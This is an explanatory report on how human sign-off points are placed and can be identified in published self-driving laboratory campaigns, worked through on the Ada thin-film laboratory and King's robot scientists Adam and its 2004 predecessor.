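# Where scientists signed off in published self-driving laboratory campaigns, and how this related to reported speed

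## What a self-driving laboratory does and where a person can sign off

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the results inform the next choice. Researchers use such laboratories to look for drugs, catalysts, battery electrolytes and materials for solar cells. Adam, a robot system for yeast genetics (2009), and Eve, its successor for drug discovery (2015), were early landmarks, both in biology. Brown, Soni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* that materials science followed more slowly, partly because robots handle powders and thick slurries less easily than liquids. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) calls a laboratory self-driving only if the selection and interpretation of experiments form part of a closed feedback loop. This excludes a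 machine that fills a plate to a chemist's fixed plan.

People take part in all of these laboratories, but at different times and with different powers. One scientist may set a goal and return when the run is over, while another may read every list of experiments before the robot starts. Both cases involve a "sign-off point", meaning a point at which a person decided, or could have refused, what the laboratory would run or which results would be accepted. Few papers use the word "approval", so a reader usually has to infer the sign-off points from who decided what.

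### One closed loop, step by step

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the steps in their simplest form. A commercial robot mixed food dye and water to reproduce a colour, defined as a target absorbance (how strongly a liquid blocks light) at three wavelengths. The candidate space, the set of options the software can choose from, held every combination of red, yellow and blue dye and water that added up to 250 microlitres. The software picked one combination, the robot pipetted and mixed it in one well of a plastic plate, and a plate reader measured the absorbance. The software then compared the reading with the target and used the result to pick the next mixture.

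One pass through this loop is a round, and the whole series of experiments towards a stated goal is a campaign. Each campaign here stopped after 48 mixtures, which took about four hours. For the final claim, the team counted a reading as a match if it fell within the plate reader's specified measurement error.

The team ran six campaigns, and nobody intervened in any of them. People had chosen the targets, dyes, total volume, wavelengths, error band and number of mixtures (48) beforehand. Some of those decisions affected the results. One campaign matched its target at mixture 21 but ran another 27 because the stopping rule was a count. Three wavelengths also do not determine a liquid's whole spectrum, so two liquids with different spectra could pass as a match, and the software could not have fixed this by choosing different mixtures.

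### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next experiment

Three of the six campaigns used Bayesian optimisation, which *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes as the most widely adopted method for guiding experiments in these laboratories. The method fits a probabilistic model to past results, then uses it to predict a result, with an uncertainty, for each candidate experiment. An "acquisition function" combines the prediction and uncertainty into one score. A common score is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting zero whenever it would not. Suppose the best dye mixture so far misses its target by 0.10 units. The model predicts that mixture A will miss by 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and that mixture B will miss by 0.11, with a standard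 deviation of 0.05. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the expected improvement is (b − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where b is the best miss so far, μ the predicted miss, σ its standard deviation, z = (b − μ)/σ, and Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. The expected improvement is about 0.010 for A and 0.015 for B. The software therefore runs B, which probably won't beat the best result so far but could beat it by a wide margin.

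The model needs some data before it can predict anything, so Qin and colleagues began each Bayesian campaign with 12 random mixtures, then used a version of expected improvement to choose the other 36 one at a time. The remaining three campaigns used a language model instead of the Bayesian optimiser. The language model needed fewer mixtures on all three targets, including one that Bayesian optimisation never matched. Both methods searched the same space for the same goal, and the change of method did not alter which decisions people made.

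### Four positions for human sign-off

A person can first sign off before the run, when they set the goal, the candidate space, the budget and the stopping rule. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, built this sign-off into their software. A language-model agent chose which of 28 small reactions to measure next on a chemical analyser. An expert first approved the objective, the measurement method, the number of injections into the instrument and the list of permitted samples, and then separately switched execution on. After that, the agent needed no approval for individual measurements.

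A person in this position can rule out whole classes of experiment if the software enforces the limits. They cannot judge particular experiments, because nobody yet knows which ones the software will pick, or react to results that have not come in. The limits they approve may also affect how the software searches, perhaps without their realizing it. Liu and colleagues later replayed the stored measurements to the same agent under different budgets. Under tighter budgets, the agent typically reached the best reaction at around the seventh injection. With a budget large enough for the whole plate, it went through the samples in order and reached the best reaction at the 21st. Only one replay used that largest budget, so the pattern may not hold.

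Many laboratories work in batches, groups of experiments that the software chooses or the machines run together, and a person can also sign off between batches. After seeing the last results and the next list of experiments, the person can remove candidates, add others, change the goal or end the campaign. This review can catch a search that has drifted toward useless experiments, but not a problem within a batch. If the third sample of 90 reveals a contaminated stock solution, the remaining 87 will probably run before anyone looks. Batch size therefore sets the approval granularity, which is how much work one human decision covers. It also affects how fast the software learns. In *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery*, Hung, Yager and colleagues (2024) recommend small batches with frequent feedback when each experiment is expensive, and large parallel batches when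 the feedback means little without a lot of data.

The most detailed form of sign-off is approving each experiment, which lets a person stop a bad one before it uses up any material. But the loop then waits for a human every time, which in the dye-mixing campaigns would have meant a decision roughly every five minutes for four hours. It is also unclear how well the person could decide. Lee and colleagues point out that the models behind Bayesian optimisation can operate as black boxes, with little visible rationale for a proposal. Someone who saw only the predictions for mixtures A and B above would probably refuse B, and a reviewer who did that all day would remove the exploration that makes the method work. A person can usefully refuse an experiment for reasons the model does not account for, such as a hazard or a known instrument fault.

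The last point at which a person can sign off is after the run, when people decide whether to accept the results. In Liu and colleagues' campaign, three organic chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the product, and the team made a reference sample of the compound to confirm it. Such checks can prevent a false claim from being published, but they come too late to recover the time and material or to correct the search. If the software misread a measurement early on, every later choice was already based on the error.

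An emergency stop fits none of the four positions, because it lets a person end a run without giving them any particular experiment to review. Liu and colleagues provided one but never used it in the physical campaign. The longest stretch of that campaign without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 samples.

A campaign can also include sign-offs that its official procedure does not mention. In one campaign, about 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher asked the agent to measure every sample and raised the cap from 20 injections to 30. The interface could not amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record and bypassed the approval step. Someone who read only the description of the approval system would conclude that people decided once, at the start.

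### Manual labour and exceptions

Much of the work people do in these laboratories doesn't involve choosing experiments. Hung and colleagues cite a project that searched for better ways to charge batteries. Software analysed the data and chose what to test next, while people put the cells into the test machine, started and ended the cycling, and decided when the experiment was complete. That last decision was a sign-off, whereas loading the cells was manual labour, though the same person may have done both. Their other example, an automated stand for testing electrolytes, needed people only to refill the liquids, which is also manual labour.

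Fixing faults can take up a lot of a campaign's time without giving anyone a say in its direction. A fault that halts a step until a person or a recovery program clears it is called an exception. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) simulated three kinds in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*: a robot stopped halfway through moving a vial, a vial holder was missing at the start of a run, and a gripper dropped a vial. Operators fixed each one from a workstation, steering the robot arm with a hand-held controller. They needed skill and some judgement about movement, but the workflow had already set the experiment.

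The distinction between handling a fault and signing off is less clear when the fault requires a choice about evidence. In the campaign by Liu and colleagues, two samples gave no usable data, and the agent flagged them as probable failed transfers. At the end, the researcher asked for both to go back in the queue. This counts as sign-off, even though a fault prompted it, because the researcher was deciding what to run. A researcher who quietly discards an odd reading as a "failed run" is likewise deciding which results to keep.

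### Levels of laboratory autonomy

Hung and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Toyota Research Institute, surveyed materials researchers about how much automation they want. They interviewed experts to shape the questions, advertised the survey by email and social media in spring 2023, and received 102 responses. The team warns that the results may be biased because respondents selected themselves, and not everyone answered every question. Of the 55 researchers who named the slowest step in their work, 64% wanted to automate it. Of the 54 experimentalists who answered a question about which tasks should stay with people, only 26% were comfortable with automating their full workflow.

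The others wanted to keep some tasks in human hands, mainly forming ideas, designing experiments, interpreting data and adjusting delicate experiments as they run. One respondent observed that working through data step by step can reveal irregularities that are not visible in the processed data set. Some people with little experience of automation simply enjoyed the bench work. Experts in laboratory automation reported no worries about trusting it, while non-experts wanted a separate, non-automated way to check its output. To the survey team's surprise, respondents preferred not to automate tasks they saw as unsafe. One concern was that a robot sharing a room with people might not recognise a hazard. These answers record preferences from 2023 and cannot show what people did in any given campaign. They do suggest that many laboratories keep a human step because someone wants it there, and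 not only because the engineering is unfinished.

The team used these answers to build a scale from L0 (no automation) to L5 (full autonomy). It rates a laboratory on five kinds of activity: physical execution, data analysis, interpretation, decision-making, and communication between the steps. To reach a level, a laboratory must meet a minimum in all five. Up to L2, automation assists people, who generally remain responsible for interpretation and decisions. From L3 upwards, software takes over those tasks and people step in as necessary. The battery project's software decided what to test, which would have suited L3, but the project stayed at L2 because people had to link the steps by hand. The electrolyte stand reached L3, and the difference between the two grades lies mostly in manual labour.

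King's six-level scale follows the human role more closely. Level 2 systems need substantial human selection or approval, whereas at Level 3 people specify the objective, the available actions and the boundaries, and the system runs the loop within those limits. King also insists on reporting autonomy separately from capability, since a closely supervised system may be highly capable and an unsupervised one may produce trivial or wrong results.

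The labels differ even for a single well-known laboratory. Wu and colleagues put the Berkeley A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders, at level IV of five, along with Adam and the thin-film laboratory Ada. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) places the A-Lab at Level 5 and describes its loop as entirely independent of human supervision. In 2024, a year after the A-Lab's results appeared, Hung and colleagues saw only a few discovery laboratories entering L3.

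### The human role in the reviews of 2026

Recent reviews do not agree on the person's role. According to Lee and colleagues, the researcher's position in these workflows is "still not clearly defined", and most platforms have no structured way to take in human feedback during a campaign. They propose checkpoints that pause the work for expert review when data look anomalous, when safety is in question or when an experiment would use costly resources. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* that many deployments still need people to define objectives, update constraints, approve batches and recover from cascades of failures. The first three are sign-off as this report uses the term, while the fourth is mostly clearing exceptions.

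In bioprocessing, which grows cells or microbes to make products, Helleckes, Putz and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, expect hybrid laboratories with lasting human oversight. They want explicit tiers that separate what a system may only suggest from what it may do, and compulsory human checks when measurements fall outside the expected range. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) asserts that in self-driving laboratories a human still decides whether a proposed design of experiments is feasible, useful and informative. This is too strong if applied to every individual experiment, because nobody judged the single mixtures in the dye campaigns, but it holds up much better for the design as a whole, which people did set. Brown and colleagues likewise leave the choice of research problem to the practitioner, but accept that some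 workflows may run with no human step.

A self-driving laboratory campaign can truthfully be called "autonomous" even if people chose the goal, defined the candidate space, capped the budget and later discarded half the results. The word normally refers to what happened inside the loop, and people make most of their decisions before or after it. Laboratory papers would be more useful if they listed each human decision, so that readers did not have to infer most of them. *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (2026) recommends that reports on software agents that analyse biological data state which decisions require human review and how an intervention changes the workflow, and list the approval points along with the failures and repairs.

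## How to find the sign-off points in a paper, worked through on Ada

Most laboratory papers contain no such list, but readers can rebuild one from passages that tend to appear in the same places in each paper. Ada, a thin-film laboratory at the University of British Columbia, is a good practice case because its team published three studies on successive versions of the machine and described the methods in detail. The main example here is the 2022 study of palladium films by MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues, *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties*.

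### What to record

The reader goes through the closed loop step by step, from the choices people made before it ran to what they did with the results. For each step, the reader records who decided, listing both people and software if people wrote a rule that software later applied. The reader then records how much work one decision covered, which is the approval granularity.

The next question is whether the work waited for the decision. A decision made a month before the campaign adds no time to it, but one that must be made before the robot can pick up the next vial lengthens every round. Robots also wait for people to refill supplies, and the sheet should record those waits separately so that manual labour isn't mistaken for oversight.

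The last entry is whether the researchers state all this or the reader infers it, and from what evidence. Some inferences are much stronger than others. If a robot ran all night in an empty building, almost certainly nobody in the room approved its overnight experiments, but it is only a guess that nobody checked the results the next morning.

### Where to look, in order

The abstract comes first because it contains the claims to check. The phrase "without human intervention" carries little information there, because it is part of how the field defines itself. *What is missing in autonomous discovery* (2023), an article on the field's open problems, includes "without requiring human intervention" in its definition of a self-driving laboratory. Jensen (2023) and co-authors more usefully distinguish automation, which makes a process happen without human action, from autonomy, which gives a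 system agency and flexibility in what it does. In an abstract, "autonomous" may mean that a robot worked all night on experiments a chemist picked one by one, or that software picked every experiment while people carried the samples.

The grammatical subject of these claims does not show who made the decisions. In the introduction to an earlier preprint of the palladium article, MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues (2021), *Advancing the Pareto front for thin-film materials using a self-driving laboratory*, the team wrote "we identified previously untested conditions". In the published article, the subject of that sentence is "our self-driving laboratory", although both versions report the same 253 experiments. The sentence about larger films changed in the same way. In the preprint, the researchers used the new conditions to make uniform films on larger pieces of glass. In the article, the self-driving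 laboratory identifies conditions suitable for making such films, though a member of the team made them outside the loop.

The next step is to check the methods section for ranges, fixed values and the word "manual". A range shows where someone set the limits of the candidate space, and a fixed value shows a variable that someone chose not to explore. "Manual" is ambiguous because researchers use it for both labour and choice. MacLeod and colleagues prepared their stock solutions manually, which is only labour, but they also "manually selected" eight starting conditions, which is a sign-off point.

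Supplementary notes hold material that would clutter an article, such as trial experiments from before the campaign, lists of starting conditions, failed samples, and data labels that include dates. They are the best source for finding the sign-off points in Ada.

The next thing to check is the author contributions statement. In the palladium study, three researchers "designed and performed" the optimisation experiments, two people, including one of those three, configured the algorithm, and someone else did the spray coating that followed. "Designed and performed" covers both decisions and labour, so it doesn't show who chose what. The statement does show that the work was handed over between the campaigns and the follow-up tests, and a handover is a good place to look for a decision.

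Some journals also publish the referees' reports. The *Peer Review File* for *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry*, for example, contains the referees' comments on the first version and the authors' replies. If a referee asks what the people did, the reply may include details that the article leaves out. If there is no such file, the next best option is to compare the preprint with the final version.

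The last step is to check for corrections on the article's web page, where journals attach them, because a copy saved elsewhere may lack them. Later papers and theses from the same laboratory are also worth checking, since researchers may explain what went wrong in one campaign only when they introduce the next.

### Palladium films: the choices before the first experiment

Combustion synthesis makes a metal coating from a liquid. The team mixed palladium nitrate with a fuel, put a drop on a glass slide and heated it until the two reacted, giving off gases and leaving a palladium film. Hotter processing usually gives a film that conducts better, but it rules out coating many plastics, and earlier work with this technique had needed 250 °C. The team wanted to map the whole trade-off between temperature and conductivity, which they call a Pareto front. This is the set of films for which neither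 property can improve without the other getting worse. Choosing the whole front was already a sign-off, because they could instead have fixed a temperature limit and looked for the best conductor below it.

The researchers let the software vary the blend of two fuels, the ratio of fuel to oxidiser, the concentration of the liquid, and the annealing temperature (how hot the oven got), from 180 to 280 °C. The article covers the choice of fuels in one clause, where the researchers say they had "independently identified" glycine and acetylacetone. The supplement to the MacLeod and colleagues preprint describes the test behind that choice. Someone put drops containing glycine, acetylacetone or urea on glass, let them dry, set them on a hotplate and watched. The glycine and acetylacetone mixtures changed appearance sooner than the urea ones and conducted after heating on a hotplate set to 350 °C.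 The urea films needed more heat, and the researchers did not take urea further. No mixture gave a metallic film below 180 °C, which is also the bottom of Ada's temperature range, so the range probably came from this test as well.

A reader who started the record on the first day of the campaign would miss these earlier decisions. The algorithm could not have found a good urea recipe, because a person judging by eye had removed urea from the candidate space. That may well have been the right call, and it saved experiments, but it means Ada searched for the best low-temperature recipe only within limits that people had set.

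Preparing Ada's stock solutions was manual labour, but it included a decision that is easy to miss. People dissolved each ingredient at 12 milligrams per millilitre, filled small vials and put them in a tray. Choosing 12 set the highest concentration the algorithm could test, because Ada made each ink by diluting the stock solutions with water and could not concentrate them. The limit probably did no harm in this case, since the best films came from concentrations near 6.

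Ada's team picked eight starting conditions by hand to span most of the design space, whereas the dye-mixing team in the previous section started its optimiser on random mixtures. The supplement lists the eight conditions, with annealing temperatures of 200, 220 or 260 °C and fuel blends from pure glycine to pure acetylacetone. All four campaigns started with the same eight, so this one set of choices covered 32 experiments.

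People also decided how the software would score a result. The algorithm extends expected improvement to two goals by using the area under the Pareto front, measured from a "reference point" that marks the worst outcome of any interest. The team set that point at 280 °C and 5% of the best conductivity so far. Suppose Ada has made one film at 220 °C with a conductivity of 10, in made-up units, and another at 260 °C with a conductivity of 20. The reference conductivity is then 1. The first film covers an area of 60 degrees by 9 units, or 540. The second adds 20 degrees by 10 units, or 200. A new film made at 240 °C with a conductivity of 15 would add 20 degrees by 5 units, or 100. One made at 240 °C with a conductivity of 9 would add nothing, because the 220 °C film has both a lower temperature and a higher conductivity.

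The algorithm always chose the candidate with the largest expected gain in area. Because of the reference point, a film that needed the full 280 °C would have scored zero no matter how well it conducted. The people who set that point therefore influenced every later choice without reviewing any of them.

The team also decided in advance which measurements would count, which amounts to signing off on results before any exist. Ada measured each film at 97 spots. Software dropped spots with no conductance, removed outliers by a fixed rule and averaged the rest. If no spots remained, it passed a conductivity of zero to the optimiser. The team adopted this procedure because the dried drops were uneven, but it meant that a patchy film could score as well as a continuous one if its good patches conducted well.

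### During the four campaigns

In each of the four campaigns, after the eight starting conditions, the algorithm chose more than 50 experiments, one at a time. There were 253 experiments in total. If all of them belong to these campaigns, people picked 32 and the algorithm picked 221, about 55 per campaign.

MacLeod and colleagues report that every step in the workflow ran without human intervention, at about two samples an hour. They never mention anyone approving an experiment that the algorithm had picked, but this is weak evidence that nobody did, because researchers rarely report brief checks that don't change a run. The stronger evidence is that Ada could run unattended for 40 to 60 experiments, or 20 to 30 hours. Each choice depended on results that came in during that time, so approving every experiment would have required someone to respond about every half hour, day and night. We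 can therefore record the absence of such approval as a well-supported inference, but we do not know whether anyone followed the run remotely and could have stopped it.

"Could run unattended" also describes what Ada was capable of, not how long it actually ran alone, so 30 hours should not be recorded as the unattended run time.

Ada could run 40 to 60 experiments before it ran out of supplies such as pipette tips, vials, glass slides and solutions. An average campaign had about 63 experiments, so Ada would normally have needed at least one refill per campaign. A person had to refill the supplies, and the robot had to wait if something ran out first. That person could also look at the results and end the campaign, but the researchers give no stopping rule, so it's not clear what ended each one. The 253 experiments can't be divided equally among four campaigns, so the campaigns differed in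 length. This suggests that they had no fixed budget of experiments, although a few failed runs could also explain the difference.

The preprint's supplement labels the campaigns with dates and times that look like starting times: 18 and 23 December 2020, then 4 and 12 January 2021. At two samples an hour, 253 experiments take a little over five days, but the first and last labels are 25 days apart. The Christmas holidays account for some of that gap, and preparation may account for more. A person presumably decided to start each new campaign, but the starting conditions stayed the same, and there is no sign that anyone used the gaps to change the goal or the candidate space. The figure of two samples an hour therefore describes Ada's speed only while it was running.

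### After the campaigns

Ada's films were dried drops less than two centimetres across, but industry would want even coatings over large areas. The team therefore took three recipes from the Pareto front, for 191, 200 and 226 °C, and sprayed each onto three glass slides. A supplementary table lists these recipes as "chosen for spray coating", but the researchers do not explain why they chose them over others on the front. This is a clear sign-off on results, because people had to decide which of the algorithm's findings deserved more work before the spray tests could begin.

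The 226 °C recipe gave films that conducted about as well as those from sputtering, a standard vacuum method. Films from the 191 °C recipe had an average conductivity of 1.1 × 10⁵ siemens per metre, about 1% of the value for solid palladium, and the three slides ranged from 0.3 × 10⁵ to 1.7 × 10⁵. The claim that the method works below 200 °C therefore depends on films of quite variable quality, though the 200 °C films were better and more consistent.

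Spraying also required the team to set the nozzle's speed and height and the flow of liquid and gas, which the campaigns had not covered. Rupnow's 2023 thesis, *A self-driving laboratory designed to optimize scalable spray coating of metal solutions*, describes having to define these settings without prior knowledge as an unexpected complication. The article's abstract does not mention that the best-conducting films in the study depended on settings that people had chosen and no algorithm had tested.

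The researchers also ran simulations to compare their algorithm with random search, but these came after the experiments and had no effect on them.

### Ada before and after the palladium study

Ada's first study, *Self-driving laboratory for accelerated discovery of thin-film materials* (MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues, 2019 preprint; journal version 2020), was on spiro-OMeTAD, a material that carries positive charge out of some solar cells. Software varied the amount of a cobalt additive and the heating time to make charge move through the film as easily as possible. Measuring that directly would have taken too long, so people devised a quicker substitute, conductance divided by the film's absorption of light, and later checked it against devices they built by hand. In each of two campaigns of 35 samples, the software picked the first sample at random and the rest based on earlier results,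 so people chose none of the samples, unlike in the palladium study.

Ada needed manual work far more often, however. It made a sample about every 20 minutes and ran out of supplies every seven samples, so it could work alone for only about 2 hours and 20 minutes. MacLeod's 2022 thesis, *A self-driving laboratory for optimizing thin-film materials*, describes this study as optimisation "without ongoing human intervention", which is accurate if "intervention" means choosing experiments but not if it includes refilling the racks. The refills may have taken up much of the elapsed time. At 20 minutes each, 35 samples need less than 12 hours, while the team reports that each campaign took "under 30 h" with restocking included. If the true figure was near 30, Ada spent more time idle than working, and none of the known causes of the delay was a person considering an experiment. The team did try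 to reduce idle time by having the software work out its next choice in advance, which saved about a minute per experiment.

The workflow diagram also leaves out one sign-off, the researchers' decision to exclude one failed sample in each campaign from their later analyses. In the first campaign, a brief power failure in the spectrometer produced a score of 2,600, when no genuine sample in that campaign scored above 734. The robot sent each result to the optimiser immediately, so the false reading probably entered the model before anyone excluded it. The optimiser had already been testing similar conditions, so we cannot tell from the table of samples whether the error distorted the search. In the second campaign, the spin coater was misaligned and no liquid landed on the slide, which gave a score of zero.

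A later check supports keeping people in that position. The team remade the top-scoring recipe from the second campaign ten times. The copies scored close to one another and averaged 656, against 748 for the original. The highest single reading in a search tends to overstate how good the recipe is, and repeating the recipe corrects for that.

After the palladium study, the team built a spray coater into Ada so that the loop could search settings that people had previously had to guess. Rupnow, MacLeod and colleagues explain in *A Self-driving Laboratory Optimizes A Scalable Process For Making Functional Coatings* that the films came out broken when they sprayed the earlier mixtures at 250 °C. Their new campaign, presented in 2022, varied seven settings, including nozzle height, ink and air flow, and the share of a slow-boiling solvent. People chose each variable because of a specific hypothesis,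 and they added the solvent partly because of their own preliminary tests. The software drew 15 starting conditions at random and used the results to choose the other 76, and Ada tried nearly all of the 91 twice. The best condition came in cycle 63 and produced films with about twice the conductivity of the best ones from the palladium study. People then applied that recipe to an area eight times larger, where it worked at least as well.

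The best nozzle height was 10 millimetres, the lowest that Ada was allowed to try, so an even lower nozzle might have done better. When an optimum lies on the edge of the candidate space, the person who set that limit influenced the result.

This version of Ada worked on up to four samples at once, and Rupnow and colleagues put its capacity at up to 100 spray-coating experiments a day without human intervention. The software had to choose new conditions before the last three samples were finished, so the greater throughput meant relying on slightly older information. A popular account by the laboratory, Inside Unmanned Systems' *Ada*, gives the figure as up to 100 cycles of experimentation and decision-making a day, which may not be the same thing. If an experiment means one sprayed film and each condition takes two films, 100 experiments involve only 50 decisions. Rupnow and colleagues use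 "experiment" for single films in some places and for pairs in others, so it is unclear which the 100 refers to. Speed comparisons therefore need to count conditions and films separately.

### The completed record for Ada

"Beforehand" in the fourth column means that the decision was in place before the robot started, so no experiment had to wait for it.

| Step | Who decided | What one decision covered | Did work wait for it? | Stated or inferred |
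|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Palladium films** | | | | |
| Goal, four variables, two fuels | People, after a manual test of three fuels | All four campaigns | Beforehand | Stated |
| Temperature range and 12 mg/mL ceiling | People | All four campaigns | Beforehand | Values stated; reason for the 180 °C limit and effect of the stock strength inferred |
| Starting conditions | People | Eight conditions, 32 experiments | Beforehand | Stated |
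| Scoring and rejection of measurements | People wrote the rules, software applied them | Every experiment | Beforehand | Stated |
| Each later experiment | Software | One experiment | No human approval | Choice stated; lack of approval inferred from unattended running |
| Refilling supplies | Nobody: manual labour | No decision; supplies lasted 40–60 experiments | Waited for labour once supplies ran out | Labour stated; wait inferred |
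| Starting a campaign | People | About 63 experiments | Yes | Inferred |
| Ending a campaign | Unknown | One campaign | Unknown | No stopping rule given |
| Recipes for spray tests | People | Three recipes, nine films | Yes | Choice stated, reasons not |
| Spray settings | People | All nine films | Yes | Settings stated; wait inferred |
| **First study, solar-cell material** | | | | |
| First sample | Software, at random | One sample | No | Stated |
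| Each later sample | Software | One sample | No human approval, but refills every seven samples | Choice and refills stated; lack of approval inferred |
| Removing failed samples | People | One sample per campaign | No | Removal stated; timing inferred |
| **Spray-coating campaign** | | | | |
| Seven variables and their limits | People | 91 conditions | Beforehand | Stated |
| Starting conditions | Software, at random | 15 conditions | No | Stated |
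| Each later condition | Software | One condition, normally two films | No human approval | Choice stated; lack of approval inferred |
| Recipe for the larger area | People | One recipe | Yes | Test stated; wait inferred |

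## Adam and Eve: people built the model and the library, then checked the conclusions

Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales commissioned Adam at the end of 2005. Adam tested explanations, whereas Ada's software searched for better recipes. Its task was to work out which yeast gene holds the instructions for which enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction in the cell. People therefore had to supply nearly all the assumptions about yeast built into the software, as well as a range of temperatures and concentrations. A wrong assumption could lead to a false conclusion even if every experiment ran perfectly.

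### The 2004 robot scientist

King's group had already built a simpler system and tested it on a pathway biologists had worked out, which yeast uses to make three amino acids. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the team prepared eight yeast strains, each missing one gene and unable to grow without some nutrient it could no longer make. The software chose which nutrients to add, and whether the strain grew narrowed down which enzymes the missing gene could encode.

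People set tight limits on this search. The pathway involves 22 metabolites (small molecules that a cell makes or uses), but the robot had only nine of them, and the team allowed these only singly or in pairs. That left 45 nutrient mixtures per gene, or 360 possible experiments across the eight genes. For five of the genes, even a perfect run would have left several candidate enzymes, because telling them apart required metabolites that the robot did not have.

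Each round took 48 hours, including about six hours of preparation and more than 24 of growth, and covered one experiment on each of four genes. Running all 360 experiments would have taken more than 180 days. In the team's simulations, five rounds (ten days) were enough to solve most of the genes, so the team limited the search to five.

For each round, the software picked the experiment that minimised the expected cost of reaching an answer. According to *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), this strategy was competitive with human performance. It cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. These savings were in money, not time. The saving over random choice was due in large part to one metabolite that cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest. One in five of the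 possible experiments used it, so random selection would buy it often.

The system was only semi-automated, because a person had to carry plates to and from an incubator. The Kurzweil Library's *Robot scientist outperforms humans in lab* (2004), a digest of a New Scientist story, describes this as the only human intervention. Press reports from that month disagree about oversight. In Innovations Report's *World's first "robot scientist" proves a major success in the lab* (2004), King says the robot designed experiments and interpreted data "under our supervision". In Process Engineering's *Robot baker* (2004), he says there was "no human intellectual input" in the design or interpretation. Both statements could be true if people watched the run and never overruled the robot, but a reader who saw only one report could easily record the wrong sign-off point.

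### How Adam got from a model to an experiment

Adam's software started from a model of yeast metabolism written as logical statements, covering about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites. According to the *Supporting Online Material* for the team's 2009 results, the software first listed the reactions that yeast was thought to carry out but for which the model had no gene. The team calls the enzymes behind these reactions "orphans". The software kept the reactions that the model needed to get from nutrients to the substances a cell needs, since losing them should disturb growth. For each one, it looked up genes that make the same class of enzyme in other organisms, then searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each close match became a hypothesis, because similar sequences often come from a common ancestor and may have kept its function.

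One of the orphan enzymes helps yeast make the amino acid lysine. The database held a single gene for this enzyme, from the brown rat, and the search found three yeast genes that resembled it: YER152C, YJL060W and YGL202W. This gave the software three hypotheses, one for each gene. All three could be true, since several genes can encode the same enzyme.

The software next had to predict something that Adam could measure. It looked for metabolites within two reactions of the orphan enzyme and checked them against the list of chemicals in stock, which left three. If YER152C encodes the enzyme, yeast without that gene should respond to those metabolites differently from normal yeast. For example, if adding lysine sped up growth by 2% in normal yeast and by 10% in the strain without the gene, the evidence would be the difference of 8 percentage points. Slow growth in that strain both with and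 without lysine would not show whether the gene encodes the enzyme.

Most of these gaps were small, because biologists had already found the genes whose loss has an obvious effect, so Adam repeated each measurement many times. A 96-well plate held 24 copies of each of four combinations: normal yeast and the altered strain, each with and without the metabolite. The software spread the copies across the plate so that differences in conditions, such as a warm corner, would not favour one group. Adam measured how cloudy each well became as the yeast multiplied, and the software fitted a growth curve to the readings.

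In the last step, a statistical test, the software trained decision trees to tell the altered strain's response from the normal one's, using features such as the maximum growth rate and the delay before growth began. It then estimated the probability that the trees would do at least as well if the wells were labelled at random. A low probability indicated that the two strains responded differently.

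### What people decided before the run

People chose to focus on orphan enzymes. The *Supporting Online Material* describes this focus as a heuristic for directing Adam to areas where new knowledge was likely. People also chose the strain collection, the stock of metabolites, the plate design and the statistical tests. As with the 2004 robot, the software could not propose an experiment that needed a metabolite not in stock.

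The model and the gene database influenced the conclusions more. Most of the gene data came from KEGG, a public database, and the team froze their copy in October 2006. The software treated anything missing from that copy as an open question. The model also left out the mechanisms by which a cell switches its enzymes on and off, so the software could not use them to explain a change in growth.

The team had also edited the model by hand, correcting it wherever they noticed conflicts, "before allowing automated generation of hypotheses" (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010, *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*). This was a sign-off point where one decision covered every hypothesis that followed. It is easy to miss because it appears in a reply to an objection about errors in public databases, far from the description of how Adam works.

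### What people did during the run

The team claimed in 2009 that, once all this was in place, "no human intellectual intervention is necessary" to run cycles of simple experiments. An earlier poster, *Robot Scientist* (King and Benway, 2006), describes a design that fits this claim. The software decided after each reading whether to stop a growth run, and could order another round after updating its hypotheses. People received a warning when supplies were about to run out.

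The same 2009 article says Adam could run alone for a few days but advises keeping a technician nearby because the hardware and software were "brittle". In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, King wrote that Adam often broke down and that nobody could set it up and leave it for several weeks. Clearing these faults was exception handling and gave the technician no say in which hypothesis to test. Sparkes and colleagues write that people were still better than the robot at noticing a flawed or misplaced plate.

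King also concedes that Adam's software modules needed "some human interaction" to work together. If that meant someone fed one program's output into the next, it was manual labour, but that person could have looked at the list of experiments and stopped them. King maintains that forming and confirming hypotheses did not depend on human effort, and nothing in the team's accounts suggests that anyone vetoed an experiment. We can infer that nobody had to approve individual experiments, but we can be less sure that nobody saw them before they ran.

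### A thousand experiments a day

The team put Adam's capacity at over 1,000 new experiments a day, each lasting up to five days. Other papers from the group give lower figures. Sparkes and colleagues give "up to 1000" a day, with a typical length of four days. *An Integrated Laboratory Robotic System for Autonomous Discovery of Gene Function* (Sparkes, King and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam could carry out hundreds a day without human intervention. That paper covers the group's experience of using the machine, so its figure may be closer to ordinary practice.

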